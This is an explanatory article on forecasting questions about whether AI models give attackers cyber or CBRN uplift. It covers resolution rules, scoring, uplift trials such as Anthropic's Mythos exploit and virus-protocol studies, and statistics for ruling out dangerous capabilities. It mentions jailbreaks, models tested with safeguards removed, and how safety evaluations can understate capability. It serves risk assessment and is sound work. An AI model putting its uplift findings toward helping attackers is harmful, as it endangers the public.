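# Showing and ruling out AI help to attackers: an asymmetry in forecasting questions

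## What does a forecasting question about AI uplift ask?

In the study of AI risk, uplift is how much using an AI model raises an attacker's chance of success. The main concerns are cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. The fear is that a model could let someone with little training do work that used to need an expert. AI companies test for uplift, and several have published safety frameworks that tie a model's release to the risk they find. Forecasting platforms ask their users how likely it is that someone will show, by a given date, that a model provides this kind of help.

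One sound case or study can settle a question about AI uplift as yes if it documents a model giving uplift that meets the question's criteria. A test that finds no such uplift doesn't settle the question as no, because another user, or the same user with a better method, might have got further. The strength of this asymmetry depends on the question's wording, which varies a lot.

### Help compared with what?

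The baseline for the comparison is what comparable people achieve without the model, usually with ordinary internet access. In an early experiment by RAND (2024), an American research organisation, researchers played malign non-state actors planning a biological attack. RAND randomly assigned some teams a large language model (LLM) and internet access, and the others internet access alone. Experts then scored every team's plan. The plans made with LLMs available in summer 2023 were not significantly more viable than the rest.

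If p₀ is the chance of success at baseline and p₁ is the chance with the model, uplift is p₁ − p₀. Suppose 5 in 100 untrained people could finish some dangerous procedure with a search engine, and 15 in 100 could with both a search engine and a model. The uplift is then ten percentage points. An alarming answer from a chatbot provides no uplift if a search engine gives the same answer. One person succeeding with a model's help doesn't prove much either, because that person might have been one of the five who would have succeeded without it. Unless the baseline is close to zero, a convincing demonstration needs two groups of people, one with the model and one without, or some other good evidence of what would have happened without it.

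The question must also specify who counts as an attacker and how much help counts as uplift. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, argue that researchers should decide both before the test. In their study at Amazon, they defined a non-expert in biology as someone who had passed at least one college-level life sciences course but had not finished a degree in the field. The scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties, and the baseline was a traditional search engine. They also distinguished help with writing a new plan from help with improving an existing one.

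Their results show why the decisions matter. Graders rated some instructions as equal to an expert's across the CBRN domains, but the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. The same experiment would therefore give different answers to "can the model give expert-level instructions?" and "does it help non-experts more than a search engine does?" Gupta and colleagues similarly write that red teaming, in which experts play the attacker to find out what a model will do, can prove that dangerous capabilities exist but cannot by itself show that a whole population of non-experts gains.

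### Criteria, deadlines and scores

A forecasting question's resolution criteria are the written rules that determine which outcome it is scored on. Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, compares them to a legal contract, since two people who read them carefully should expect the same outcome from the same events. The site's *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test from the political scientist Philip Tetlock, which a question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitively whether its criteria were met. "Will AI give terrorists real help?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what "real" means. The guidelines suggest replacing such a question with several narrower ones.

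A yes-or-no question on Metaculus can resolve as Yes, No, Ambiguous or Annulled. It resolves as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and as Annulled when the facts are clear but the question did not cover them or rested on an assumption that did not hold. Metaculus does not score forecasts on Ambiguous or Annulled questions.

A forecasting question also has a default resolution, the outcome it takes if nothing decisive has been reported by its deadline. Question writers often leave this unstated. One exception is *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first*, a question on Manifold, another forecasting site, about the danger levels in OpenAI's safety framework. It resolves to the answer for "none known" if nobody knows of any crossing by 1 January 2030, "to ensure this eventually resolves". A one-sided question is one that evidence can settle in only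 one direction, with the other outcome reached by default.

Scores give forecasters a reason to be careful. A common one is the Brier score, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* defines as (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. It runs from 0 to 1, and University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains that lower scores are more accurate. A 10% forecast of uplift scores 0.01 if the question resolves NO and 0.81 if it resolves YES. A 70% forecast scores 0.49 for NO and 0.09 for YES.

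Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a simpler rule under which your score is the probability you gave to the correct outcome, with higher being better. Someone who believes 70% and reports f then expects a score of 0.7f + 0.3(1 − f), which keeps rising until f reaches 100%, so exaggerating improves their expected score. Under the Brier score, the same person expects 0.7(1 − f)² + 0.3f², which is lowest, and therefore best, at f = 0.7. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. But the Brier score rewards an honest probability that the question will resolve YES, which on a one-sided question can be well below the probability that the model gives uplift.

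### One case against every case

Behind most uplift questions is a claim of this form: some user, with some method, gets real help from this model by this date. Write H(u, m) for "user u, working with method m, gets real help from the model before the deadline". The claim is then

∃u ∃m H(u, m)

which reads "there is a user and there is a method such that H holds". One such pair proves it. The denial is

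∀u ∀m ¬H(u, m)

or "for every user and every method, H fails". Ten failed pairs are consistent with the denial and so are ten thousand, but neither number proves it while untried pairs remain.

In the 1930s, the philosopher Karl Popper put this difference at the centre of an account of science. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the standard examples. Finding a unicorn would verify "unicorns exist", but nobody can definitively show that the claim is false, because failing to see a unicorn in one place does not rule out one somewhere else. Popper called claims like this, with no limits of place or time, strictly existential. By contrast, a single black swan refutes "all swans are white", though no number of white swans can prove it.

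The claim "Some AI will some day help somebody build a weapon" is strictly existential, so no evidence could ever count decisively against it. Forecasting questions are seldom that open. Naming a model excludes all later models, and adding a deadline excludes next year's tools and jailbreaks, which are inputs or methods that make a model give help its safeguards are meant to refuse. The remaining claim covers a finite number of people and a finite period, so in principle somebody could check it case by case. Checking would be hard in practice because a popular model has millions of users, each free to try any prompt, tool or further training they can get, and a user who succeeded at something terrible would have good reason to keep quiet.

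So question writers usually ask about a report of uplift instead of the uplift itself. This changes the logic more than the deadline does. "A qualifying report appears by 31 December" is still an existential claim, but one can check the published reports and see that none qualifies, which makes a default of NO workable. However, NO then means only that nobody published the required evidence in time.

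People who test AI models had already run into the same problem. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argued that a test can show a model is capable of at least a certain task, but can't set an upper bound on its capability. If the model fails, testers have no principled way to tell whether they drew out everything it could do. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a type of software flaw, in one benchmark. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. CeSIA's *Limitations*, a section of an AI safety textbook, lists the same asymmetry first among the problems with evaluations.

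Barnett and Thiergart added two qualifications that forecasters should keep. The first weakens positive results: success on a test task shows that a model can do that task, but not how far the capability carries over to a real attack. The second strengthens negative results. For misuse by people, testers only have to find what an attacker could get out of a model, not everything it could ever do. If testers are better at this than any attacker, their failure is evidence that less skilled people would fail too. Barnett and Thiergart thought testers could reach this level in principle, but that the tests of 2024 fell far short of it. A null result can also make large uplift statistically improbable without proving that there is none.

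### Three questions from Manifold

Manifold is a prediction market where people mostly trade in play money, and the share price serves as the probability. The person who writes a question normally also resolves it. If the criteria are unclear and the writer does not settle the matter, and three moderators cannot agree on how to read them, the site's moderation rules default to N/A, which cancels the market.

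Three Manifold questions cover uplift in quite different ways. *[Carlini questions] AI system exists that has significant CBRN risk* uses wording from the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. *Will AI provide significant uplift to CBRN threat creation* is about people with a high-school education and runs to the end of 2029. *By the end of June 2025, will closed-source LLMs increase access* is about pandemic agents, and its writer started from RAND's study and a similar one by OpenAI.

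| | Carlini wording | CBRN uplift by 2030 | Pandemic agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | A model makes non-experts significantly better at dangerous tasks, going by the AI companies' reports, or by independent ones if those seem untrustworthy | Any one of five listed events | A report like RAND's or OpenAI's finds "far easier access" for participants with an LLM |
| NO | No rule | No rule | A similar report finds little change |
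| No new evidence | No rule | No rule | N/A |
| Deadline | 1 January of each year from 2026 to 2030 | 31 December 2029 | End of June 2025 |
| Odds of YES | 57% for 2026, 75% for 2027, 87% for 2030 (June 2025) | 70% (September 2025) | 63% (April 2025) |

These were small markets, so the odds are weak evidence about anything. The rules are more interesting.

In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), a post that set out about 30 forecasting questions, Carlini wanted predictions that can be proved wrong. Carlini complained that people say "AIs can never reason" when they could say that an AI will never beat a human at Go, which one game can refute. The uplift question only partly meets that standard. It in effect sets a baseline by excluding a model that acts like "a somewhat better search engine", but it gives no numerical threshold for "meaningfully" or "significantly". Its rules also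 treat a company that tested carefully and found nothing the same as a company that published nothing. The question's title is narrower than its text, which covers cyber attacks as well as CBRN weapons.

The question about 2030 lists the evidence it accepts in much more detail, and any one item is enough for YES. An official body such as the UK's AI safety institute could state that AI has materially lowered barriers for non-experts. A government-backed study could demonstrate the effect, or a peer-reviewed one could show it for at least two models. Investigators could conclude that an AI tool materially enabled a real plot. The fifth route is a new regulation or export control that cites CBRN risks from non-experts as its justification. *types of specification problems in forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a question misaligned when its letter departs from its spirit,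 and accepts a proxy only so far as it tracks what people care about. The fifth route is a poor proxy for uplift because a legislature could pass such a law purely as a precaution.

Amazon's radiological result shows how much the two sets of rules differ. It is a company's report of material uplift for non-experts, the kind of source the Carlini question relies on. To count by itself as a published study under the 2030 rules, it would need peer review and either evidence from a second model or a replication.

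Neither question includes a rule for resolving No, so presumably each resolves No by default when the date passes. Metaculus warns question writers about this kind of imbalance, where a high burden of proof makes a question more likely to resolve No. It accepts such questions if there is a clear way to reach either answer, but objects when the only realistic outcomes are Yes and annulment.

The pandemic question has the best rules of the three because they distinguish between a study that found little and no study at all. An N/A resolution cancels the market, so its 63% is best read as the chance of YES if a relevant report appears. The question's writer also defined access modestly, as a theoretical plan that experts consider workable, and named two people to give second opinions if the outcome was ambiguous.

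The question still doesn't cover a moderate improvement, which falls between "far easier" and "little change." One trader proposed that any statistically significant gain over the internet-only group should count as YES. The trader pointed to OpenAI's tests of its o1-preview model, whose answers to biological risk questions beat an expert's on accuracy 72% of the time. That comparison measures the model's capability but doesn't establish whether it provides uplift, because nobody in the tests used the model to do something they could not otherwise have done.

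Under the NO rule, a report that finds little change would resolve the question NO, even though it cannot show that no user with any method gets help. Traders were therefore betting on what the next study would find, which evidence can settle either way.

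## What does one positive demonstration settle?

One true case of H(u, m), a user who really got help, would be enough, but nobody observes H directly. What a researcher sees is a person with a model doing well at a test, and getting from there to "the model helps attackers" takes four things:

1. A baseline, either from a control group or because almost nobody could do the task unaided.
2. A result that chance or selective reporting can't easily explain. A gap between two groups of six people may be luck, and so may the one striking success that somebody picks out of forty attempts.
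3. A task close enough to an attack that people who do it better would also attack better.
4. A user like the attackers in question, with similar skills and similar access to the model. A gain for PhD biologists is weak evidence about novices.

Statistics can mostly deal with the first two. The other two require judgement, so people who agree on every number may still disagree about whether they have seen a demonstration.

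### A pass needs assumptions too

Suppose a program is just a look-up table of answers to a test of dangerous biology. It would get full marks, but it would return nothing for any question that isn't on the test. Someone who sees only the test questions and the answers couldn't tell it from a model that understands virology. So a pass is evidence of a wider ability only if we assume that whatever produced the answers also works on new questions.

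A milder version of the look-up table problem is common with today's models, because their training data may include the test questions. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, gave this as a reason for testing a model on software flaws that nobody had yet found, since those could not have been in its training data.

The table also shows when the assumption is unnecessary. An attacker doesn't need a model that understands anything, and a table with one working recipe among its entries would be enough. When the test task is itself the harmful act, such as breaking into a program that people really use, a model that succeeds is already giving the kind of help an attacker needs. The assumption matters when the test is a proxy for something else, as tests in biology nearly always are.

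The usual asymmetry can be reversed for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with automatic grading. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that a poor score is a good sign that the model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous. If any model able to help with a weapon could also answer the questions, then failing them is evidence against the ability, provided the testers got the model to do its best. Passing doesn't establish the ability, because real work involves much that the questions don't cover. A forecaster who treats positive results as decisive and negative ones as inconclusive would therefore misread most benchmark results.

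### Working exploits

A single demonstration comes closest to being decisive in computer security. An exploit uses a flaw in software, called a vulnerability, to make the software do something it shouldn't. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview. It limited access to selected organisations, which were to use the model to secure their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic had asked an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into exploits. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

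Anyone who has the exploit file can check such a result by running it again and seeing whether it gives control of the program, so no panel of graders is needed. Software can also confirm many of the underlying flaws. One tool detects memory errors as a program runs, and all 112 of the Firefox bugs that the team had reported using Opus 4.6 turned out to be real. However, outsiders couldn't check most of the new findings straight away, because over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes of some documents, which are short fingerprints that will let readers confirm later that the company already had the documents in April.

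The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports an outside test in which the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking challenges. No model could solve challenges at that level before April 2025. The model also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, a task that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

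None of this measures uplift. The comparison of 181 exploits with two is between two models, and doesn't show what a person could do without either. The closest evidence of uplift in the Anthropic post is an anecdote. Engineers at the company with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a flaw that would let them run code on another machine, and by morning they had a complete, working exploit. Hardly anyone without training could do that in a night without AI, so even one case is meaningful evidence. But engineers at an AI company are not typical novices, and they had a model that the public could not use.

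For attackers who already have skills or other AI tools, the baseline is well above zero. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and treated exploiting flaws separately from finding them. The evidence on exploits was clear. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic called the model "a step-change", and Epoch's estimate supports that description.

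Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's gain in finding flaws on a fixed budget was unclear, though the model probably wasted less of people's time on false alarms. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in free use of the model, and a larger search will find more flaws whichever model is used. Epoch also cited two pieces of evidence that older tools were already good at finding flaws. The startup AISLE reported that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. And in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

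So the same release is strong evidence of one kind of cyber uplift and weak evidence of another. If a forecasting question asks about "AI help with hacking" without separating the two, whoever resolves it has to decide which kind counts.

### Parts of a biological attack

Researchers can't ethically carry out a biological attack to see whether a model helps, so they test parts of the work, such as answering technical questions or writing plans. The positive results come from these partial tests.

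Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on work done entirely at a computer. Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds alternated between doing tasks with several leading models and doing them with only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and some programming experience typically did one longer task each, with or without models. The study used eight sets of tasks, and the longest allowed 13 hours.

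The headline figure of "4.16 times as accurate" for novices with models is an odds ratio, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. A confidence interval is roughly the range of effects that fit the data, and a ratio of 1 would mean no effect, so chance is a poor explanation here. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The control group's adjusted accuracy was about 5%, which gives odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which converts back to an accuracy of 0.219/1.219, or 18%, in line with the reported rise from about 5% to over 17%. Novices with models therefore still got more than four in five answers wrong, though they were about three and a half times as accurate as the control group, an uplift p₁ − p₀ of about 13 percentage points.

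The tasks differed in how closely they resembled an attack. On a test about fixing problems in virology experiments, novices with degrees in subjects like English and film scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while expert virologists with internet access scored 22.2%. But on the long virology task, which was the most like a real project, novices scored slightly lower with models than without, 0.534 against 0.582. Zhang and colleagues suspect that they made this task too easy for the control group by giving everyone the key scientific paper. They also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to help, so this result is weak evidence against uplift too.

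The study's main limit is that participants did no laboratory work. A trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory, published the same month, found no significant gain on its core set of tasks. Two smaller weaknesses are that participants knew whether they had a model and a few found some of the test questions online. The study is strong on access, however, because the novices used ordinary models with safeguards, and 89.6% of those with models gave no sign of having trouble getting past the safeguards.

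In 2025, before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested whether Claude helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to write a full plan. A control group had basic internet resources, and another group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The group with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group.

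Those marks are hard to interpret. Epoch AI noted that the control group scored 25%, which would put the other group at about 63%, and that Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was five times the control score. That threshold would be 125%, and Anthropic published neither the rubric nor the range of possible scores. Keeping the rubric secret is reasonable, since a list of what makes a good plan would itself help an attacker. But a plan can go from 25% to 63% by getting the easy steps right and still fail at the hardest one. The participants also had a version of Claude that an ordinary attacker could get only by stealing it or breaking its safeguards.

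Anthropic's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview describes two further trials, both with PhD-level biologists who had no weapons expertise. In the first, Anthropic gave participants 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the internet, and twelve also had Mythos Preview without safeguards. The group with the model averaged 64% of full marks and the internet-only group 37%, a statistically significant gap. The graders also checked 18 points at which a mistake would ruin the procedure. The group with the model still made 4.3 of these mistakes on average, and nobody in either group produced a complete protocol.

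thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on the report, called this an O-Ring problem, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. One critical mistake is enough to fail, so going from about ten of them to about four still means failing nearly every time. thezvi reckoned that an average of four would leave a flawless protocol about 2% of the time. That matches the standard formula for the number of independent, uncommon events, which gives e⁻⁴, or 0.018. For ten mistakes it gives 0.00005. An uplift of 27 percentage points in marks would then be an uplift of less than two points in the chance of success.

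Even that estimate may be too optimistic. With an average of 4.3 critical mistakes per protocol, the formula predicts that four or five of the twelve protocols would have fewer than four, but at most two did. Perhaps nearly everyone got certain steps wrong, in which case more attempts would help less than the formula suggests. Someone would also have to carry out a flawless protocol successfully.

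The second trial is unusual because Anthropic's rules let a single demonstration count as notable. Ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic attack, and a plan would have qualified if graders found that the model's help had substantially improved it and that it could credibly be carried out. No plan met both conditions. The trial's description mentions no control group, so the baseline was the graders' own sense of what the biologists could have done without the model.

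A newer model, Claude Mythos 5, produced stronger signs two months later. Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled at using AI and asked each pair to use the model to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists were general microbiologists and three were specialists, including two world-leading experts. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. The teams took 16 hours, and graders estimated the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But no team worked without AI, and six teams is a very small sample. In a separate exercise, five teams used the same model to plan attacks, and every plan still had critical gaps.

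### Which questions would these results settle?

Each result would settle some question wordings and leave very similar ones open.

| Evidence | Would resolve YES | Would not resolve YES |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's exploits | "A model writes working exploits for a major browser" | "Attackers find more flaws for the same money than with earlier AI tools" |
| Zhang and colleagues | "Novices with LLMs beat novices with only the internet on biosecurity-related tasks" | "Novices with LLMs do better at virology in a laboratory" |
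| Acquisition trial, 2025 | "A developer reports that a model at least doubled scores for planning to acquire a bioweapon" | "The public version of a model lets novices write a workable plan" |
| Protocol trial, 2026 | "Biologists write significantly better virus protocols with a model than with the internet alone" | "Someone with a model writes a complete protocol", or any question about novices |
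| Crop disease exercise, 2026 | "Generalists with a model beat specialists with the same model at a hard biology task" | "A model helps generalists more than internet access does" |

Real questions are rarely this specific. Carlini's question on Manifold is about non-experts doing dangerous tasks. A lenient reader could resolve it YES based on the acquisition trial, while a strict one would object that writing a plan is not a dangerous task. The Manifold question that runs to the end of 2029 is about people with a high-school education, but nearly all of the ten participants in the non-scientific group of the 2026 novice study had a degree or were studying for one.

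The acquisition trial fits Manifold's pandemic question best. It came out in May 2025, before the deadline, and like RAND's study it had a control group and expert graders. But the question requires knowing whether experts would consider any of the plans workable, and a ratio of average marks doesn't show that.

### When YES is wrong

A false YES occurs when a question resolves YES although the uplift it asks about does not exist. Chance alone will produce some. Researchers usually call a result significant if a difference that large would turn up less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. Half of those flukes favour the group with the model, so each trial of a useless model has a 2.5% chance of "finding" uplift. If ten independent teams each run one such trial, the chance that at least one of them reports uplift is

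1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.22

and with forty trials it is 64%. A question that stays open for years and accepts any study of any model gives flukes many chances. Teams that measure several outcomes and publish the best one give them more.

A significant result is also less conclusive when the trial is small. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the uplift exists, and that the trial has a 50% chance of detecting it if it does and a 2.5% chance of a false positive if it doesn't. The probability of a true positive is then 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the probability of a false positive is 0.9 × 0.025 = 0.0225. After a positive result, the forecaster should be 69% confident that the uplift exists, which is much higher than 10% but still well short of certainty.

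The main danger with the results above is probably that a resolver will accept a sound result as an answer to a broader question than it addresses, for instance by treating better answers about virology as proof that novices can make a virus. A resolver might also mistake a developer's precautionary safeguards for a finding of uplift, when the company adopted them because it could not rule uplift out. Flukes are a less likely problem, because a model that can't write exploits would be very unlikely to produce 181 of them, and the gap in the novice study is too wide to attribute to chance.

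A one-way rule makes a false YES permanent, whatever caused it. The first qualifying report ends the question, and the YES stands even if a larger trial fails to repeat the result a year later. An early null result, however, leaves the question open, so a later demonstration can still resolve it YES. The chance that a false YES has already happened can therefore only grow as the question runs.

Requiring a second, independent positive result would make a false positive much less likely. In the example with ten trials of a useless model, the chance of at least two flukes is 1 − 0.975¹⁰ − 10 × 0.025 × 0.975⁹, or about 2.5%, compared with 22% for at least one. But a real effect might go unrecorded because nobody pays to repeat an expensive trial. The Manifold question about 2030 has a similar requirement for peer-reviewed studies, which must cover a second model or be replicated. Its other four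 routes to YES have no such requirement, so a single mistaken statement by an official body would be enough to resolve it YES.

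## How much can null results rule out?

A failed test can be good evidence that a model gives attackers no real help, though it doesn't settle a one-sided question. One example is when a model fails at an easier task that every attack requires, so it could hardly help with the attack itself. Another is when many people attempt something close to an attack and few or none succeed. The first argument depends on knowing what attacks require, and the second on having enough attempts.

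### Failing at something easier

Suppose guiding a novice through growing a virus requires knowing the common reasons why cultures die. Then a model that can't explain why a culture died can't guide the novice. As with benchmarks, this reverses the usual asymmetry, because failing is more informative than passing, which proves little.

In 2024 a post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, described the "weird one-directionality" of tests like this. A model might know obscure facts about viruses and still be unable to fix a failed laboratory protocol. One that could fix protocols for an expert might be useless to a layperson who had never held a pipette and didn't know what to ask. Whenever models passed one test, companies moved on to a harder one. The post warned that models might soon match experts on every available test while decision-makers still thought the evidence of danger was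 too weak to act on.

Failing the easier test can be stronger evidence than passing it. In a made-up example, a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can help with an attack. A model that can help would pass the test 95% of the time, and one that can't would pass 40% of the time. If the model fails, the forecaster's estimate should fall from 20% to 2%. If it passes, the estimate should rise only to 37%.

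*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) states the assumption behind this argument, which is that success at the easier task must be necessary for success at the dangerous one. The assumption fails if an attacker can do the dangerous task in an unexpected way that skips the easier one. For example, an attacker whose friend is good at growing viruses doesn't need a model's help with that, but might still gain a lot from its help with something else. Barnett and Thiergart think testers could justify the assumption for misuse by people, but only if the testers understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do.

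A null result also rules out little if the test setup caused the model's failure. In the 2024 post's main example of a reassuring result, the startup Future House asked models to troubleshoot faulty protocols, and they did much worse than PhD-level researchers. But the researchers could use tools and the models couldn't, so the post's author thought models with web search might have done a lot better.

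A wide margin makes both problems less serious. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) discuss "inability arguments", which defend a model as safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They consider GPT-2, an early language model, unlikely to cause one. But they warn that better supporting software could make AI systems dangerous after release. Because this is difficult to rule out, they say developers need to show a large margin of safety. They expected inability arguments to weaken as models improved, since a system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous capabilities.

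In biology the margin disappeared quickly. Researchers released Lab-Bench, a set of tests of practical biology, in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% at correcting laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts with internet access, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties in early 2025. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models were ahead of PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work.

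According to METR's post, companies could once support safety claims by pointing to benchmarks on which their models did worse than experts, but on most biology benchmarks they no longer can. If nearly every new model passes whether or not it could help an attacker, the forecaster who started at 20% stays at about 20%. Some companies still treated such results as reassuring. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* argues that companies usually didn't explain why strong-looking results still indicated safety.

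Testers can use this approach again if they find a harder task that attackers still can't avoid. Writing a complete virus protocol may be one, and no biologist in Anthropic's 2026 trial managed it, even with Mythos Preview. But harder tests often need human participants, who are expensive. Only twelve people in that trial had the model, which limits how much their failures can rule out.

### Counting failures

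Let p be the chance that one attempt with the model succeeds, so that the chance of failure is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect or predict the others, the chance that all n fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, thirty attempts will all fail about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042), so thirty failures are fairly strong evidence against a 10% success rate. But if the chance is 1%, thirty attempts will all fail about 74% of the time, so the same result is only very weak evidence against a 1% rate.

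The usual cut-off is the rate at which a clean result, one with no successes, would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) recommends this formula for small medical studies in which no patient suffers the feared side effect. For thirty attempts it gives 9.5%. Statisticians call this a 95% upper bound, because any higher rate would produce a null result less than 5% of the time.

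When p is small, a shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer: p is about 3/n. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. The rule gives 10% for 30 attempts, 1% for 300 and 0.1% for 3,000. For the twelve biologists who had Mythos Preview, the exact formula shows that their failures are compatible with up to 22% of such biologists writing a complete protocol.

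The bound on p₁, the success rate with the model, also limits uplift, since p₁ − p₀ can't be larger than p₁. Thirty failures therefore exclude an uplift of more than 9.5 percentage points, even without a control group. A control group becomes necessary once some people with the model succeed.

Whether 9.5% is low enough depends on how many people might try. If a hundred attackers each had a 9.5% chance, nine or ten would succeed on average. Even if each had only a 1% chance, the probability of at least one success among a hundred independent attackers would be 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Yet at that 1% rate, a thirty-person test would show no successes about three times out of four. For the chance of any success among a hundred attackers to be below 5%, each one's chance must be below about 0.05%, and ruling out anything higher would take more than 5,800 attempts with no successes.

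### Tests too small for their conclusions

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, turn this reasoning into a formal test. They assume that the model succeeds at least as often as some safety threshold, and testers have to produce enough failures to reject that assumption. When they applied the method to published data, they found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims, meaning that the tests had too few trials to be likely to reach a conclusion. For example, if the threshold is 5%, twenty failures in twenty attempts are not enough, because they can't rule out success rates up to 14%.

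Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential test, in which testers update a running score after each attempt and stop once it is decisive. They calculate that the test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

Suppose testers want to tell a success rate of 10% from a rate of 1%. They accept a 5% risk of clearing a model whose rate is 10%, and a 10% risk of failing to clear one whose rate is 1%. They keep a score that starts at 1. Each failed attempt multiplies the score by 0.99/0.90 = 1.1, because failure is 1.1 times as likely at the lower rate. Each success divides it by ten, because success is ten times as likely at the higher rate. Under the standard formula, the testers rule out the higher rate when the score reaches 0.90/0.05 = 18, and give up on ruling it out if the score falls to about 0.1.

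If every attempt fails, testers can reach that conclusion after 31 attempts. If one attempt succeeds along the way, they need about 24 more failures. A fixed-length test with the same error rates would need 46 attempts, with at most one success. Testers have to set the stopping rule before they start, because if they stop whenever the result looks good, the error rates are no longer guaranteed.

Testing many capabilities at once also makes it more likely that some dangerous ones will get through by luck. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi suggest corrections, the simplest of which divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities, the permitted error for each falls from 5% to 0.5%, and thirty failures then rule out only success rates above 16%.

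In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues at MIT (2026) warn against strict corrections of this kind because they can hide real risks. The two papers are compatible because they start from opposite assumptions. Vaccaro and colleagues are concerned with studies that start by assuming no uplift, where a stricter standard makes uplift harder to find. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi assume that the danger is present, so a stricter standard makes it harder to declare a model safe.

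### "No significant difference"

When people in both groups sometimes succeed, testers have to compare two success rates. If the gap is small enough to be due to chance, they often report "no significant difference", and readers often take this to mean the model didn't help. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls this one of the most widespread misreadings in science. The result may mean that there is no worthwhile difference, or that the study was too small or its measurements too variable to detect one.

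Their remedy is equivalence testing. Researchers first decide how large an effect would matter, then test whether the data rule out one that large. The common version sets a limit on each side of zero and tests against each one. The effect counts as negligible if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the limits. Drug regulators have long used such a rule, accepting two versions of a drug as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of their measurements in the body falls between 0.80 and 1.25.

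Only the upper limit matters for uplift, because it isn't a problem if a model makes attackers less successful. This limit, called the exclusion margin, is the size of uplift that the test has to rule out. Suppose the margin is ten percentage points, and that in each of three trials of different sizes, 10% of people succeed with the internet alone and 12% succeed with the internet and a model.

| People per group | 90% interval for uplift, in percentage points | Conclusion |
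|---|---|---|
| 50 | −8 to 12 | Inconclusive |
| 500 | −1 to 5 | Uplift of ten points or more excluded |
| 5,000 | 1 to 3 | Uplift of ten points or more excluded, and a small uplift shown |

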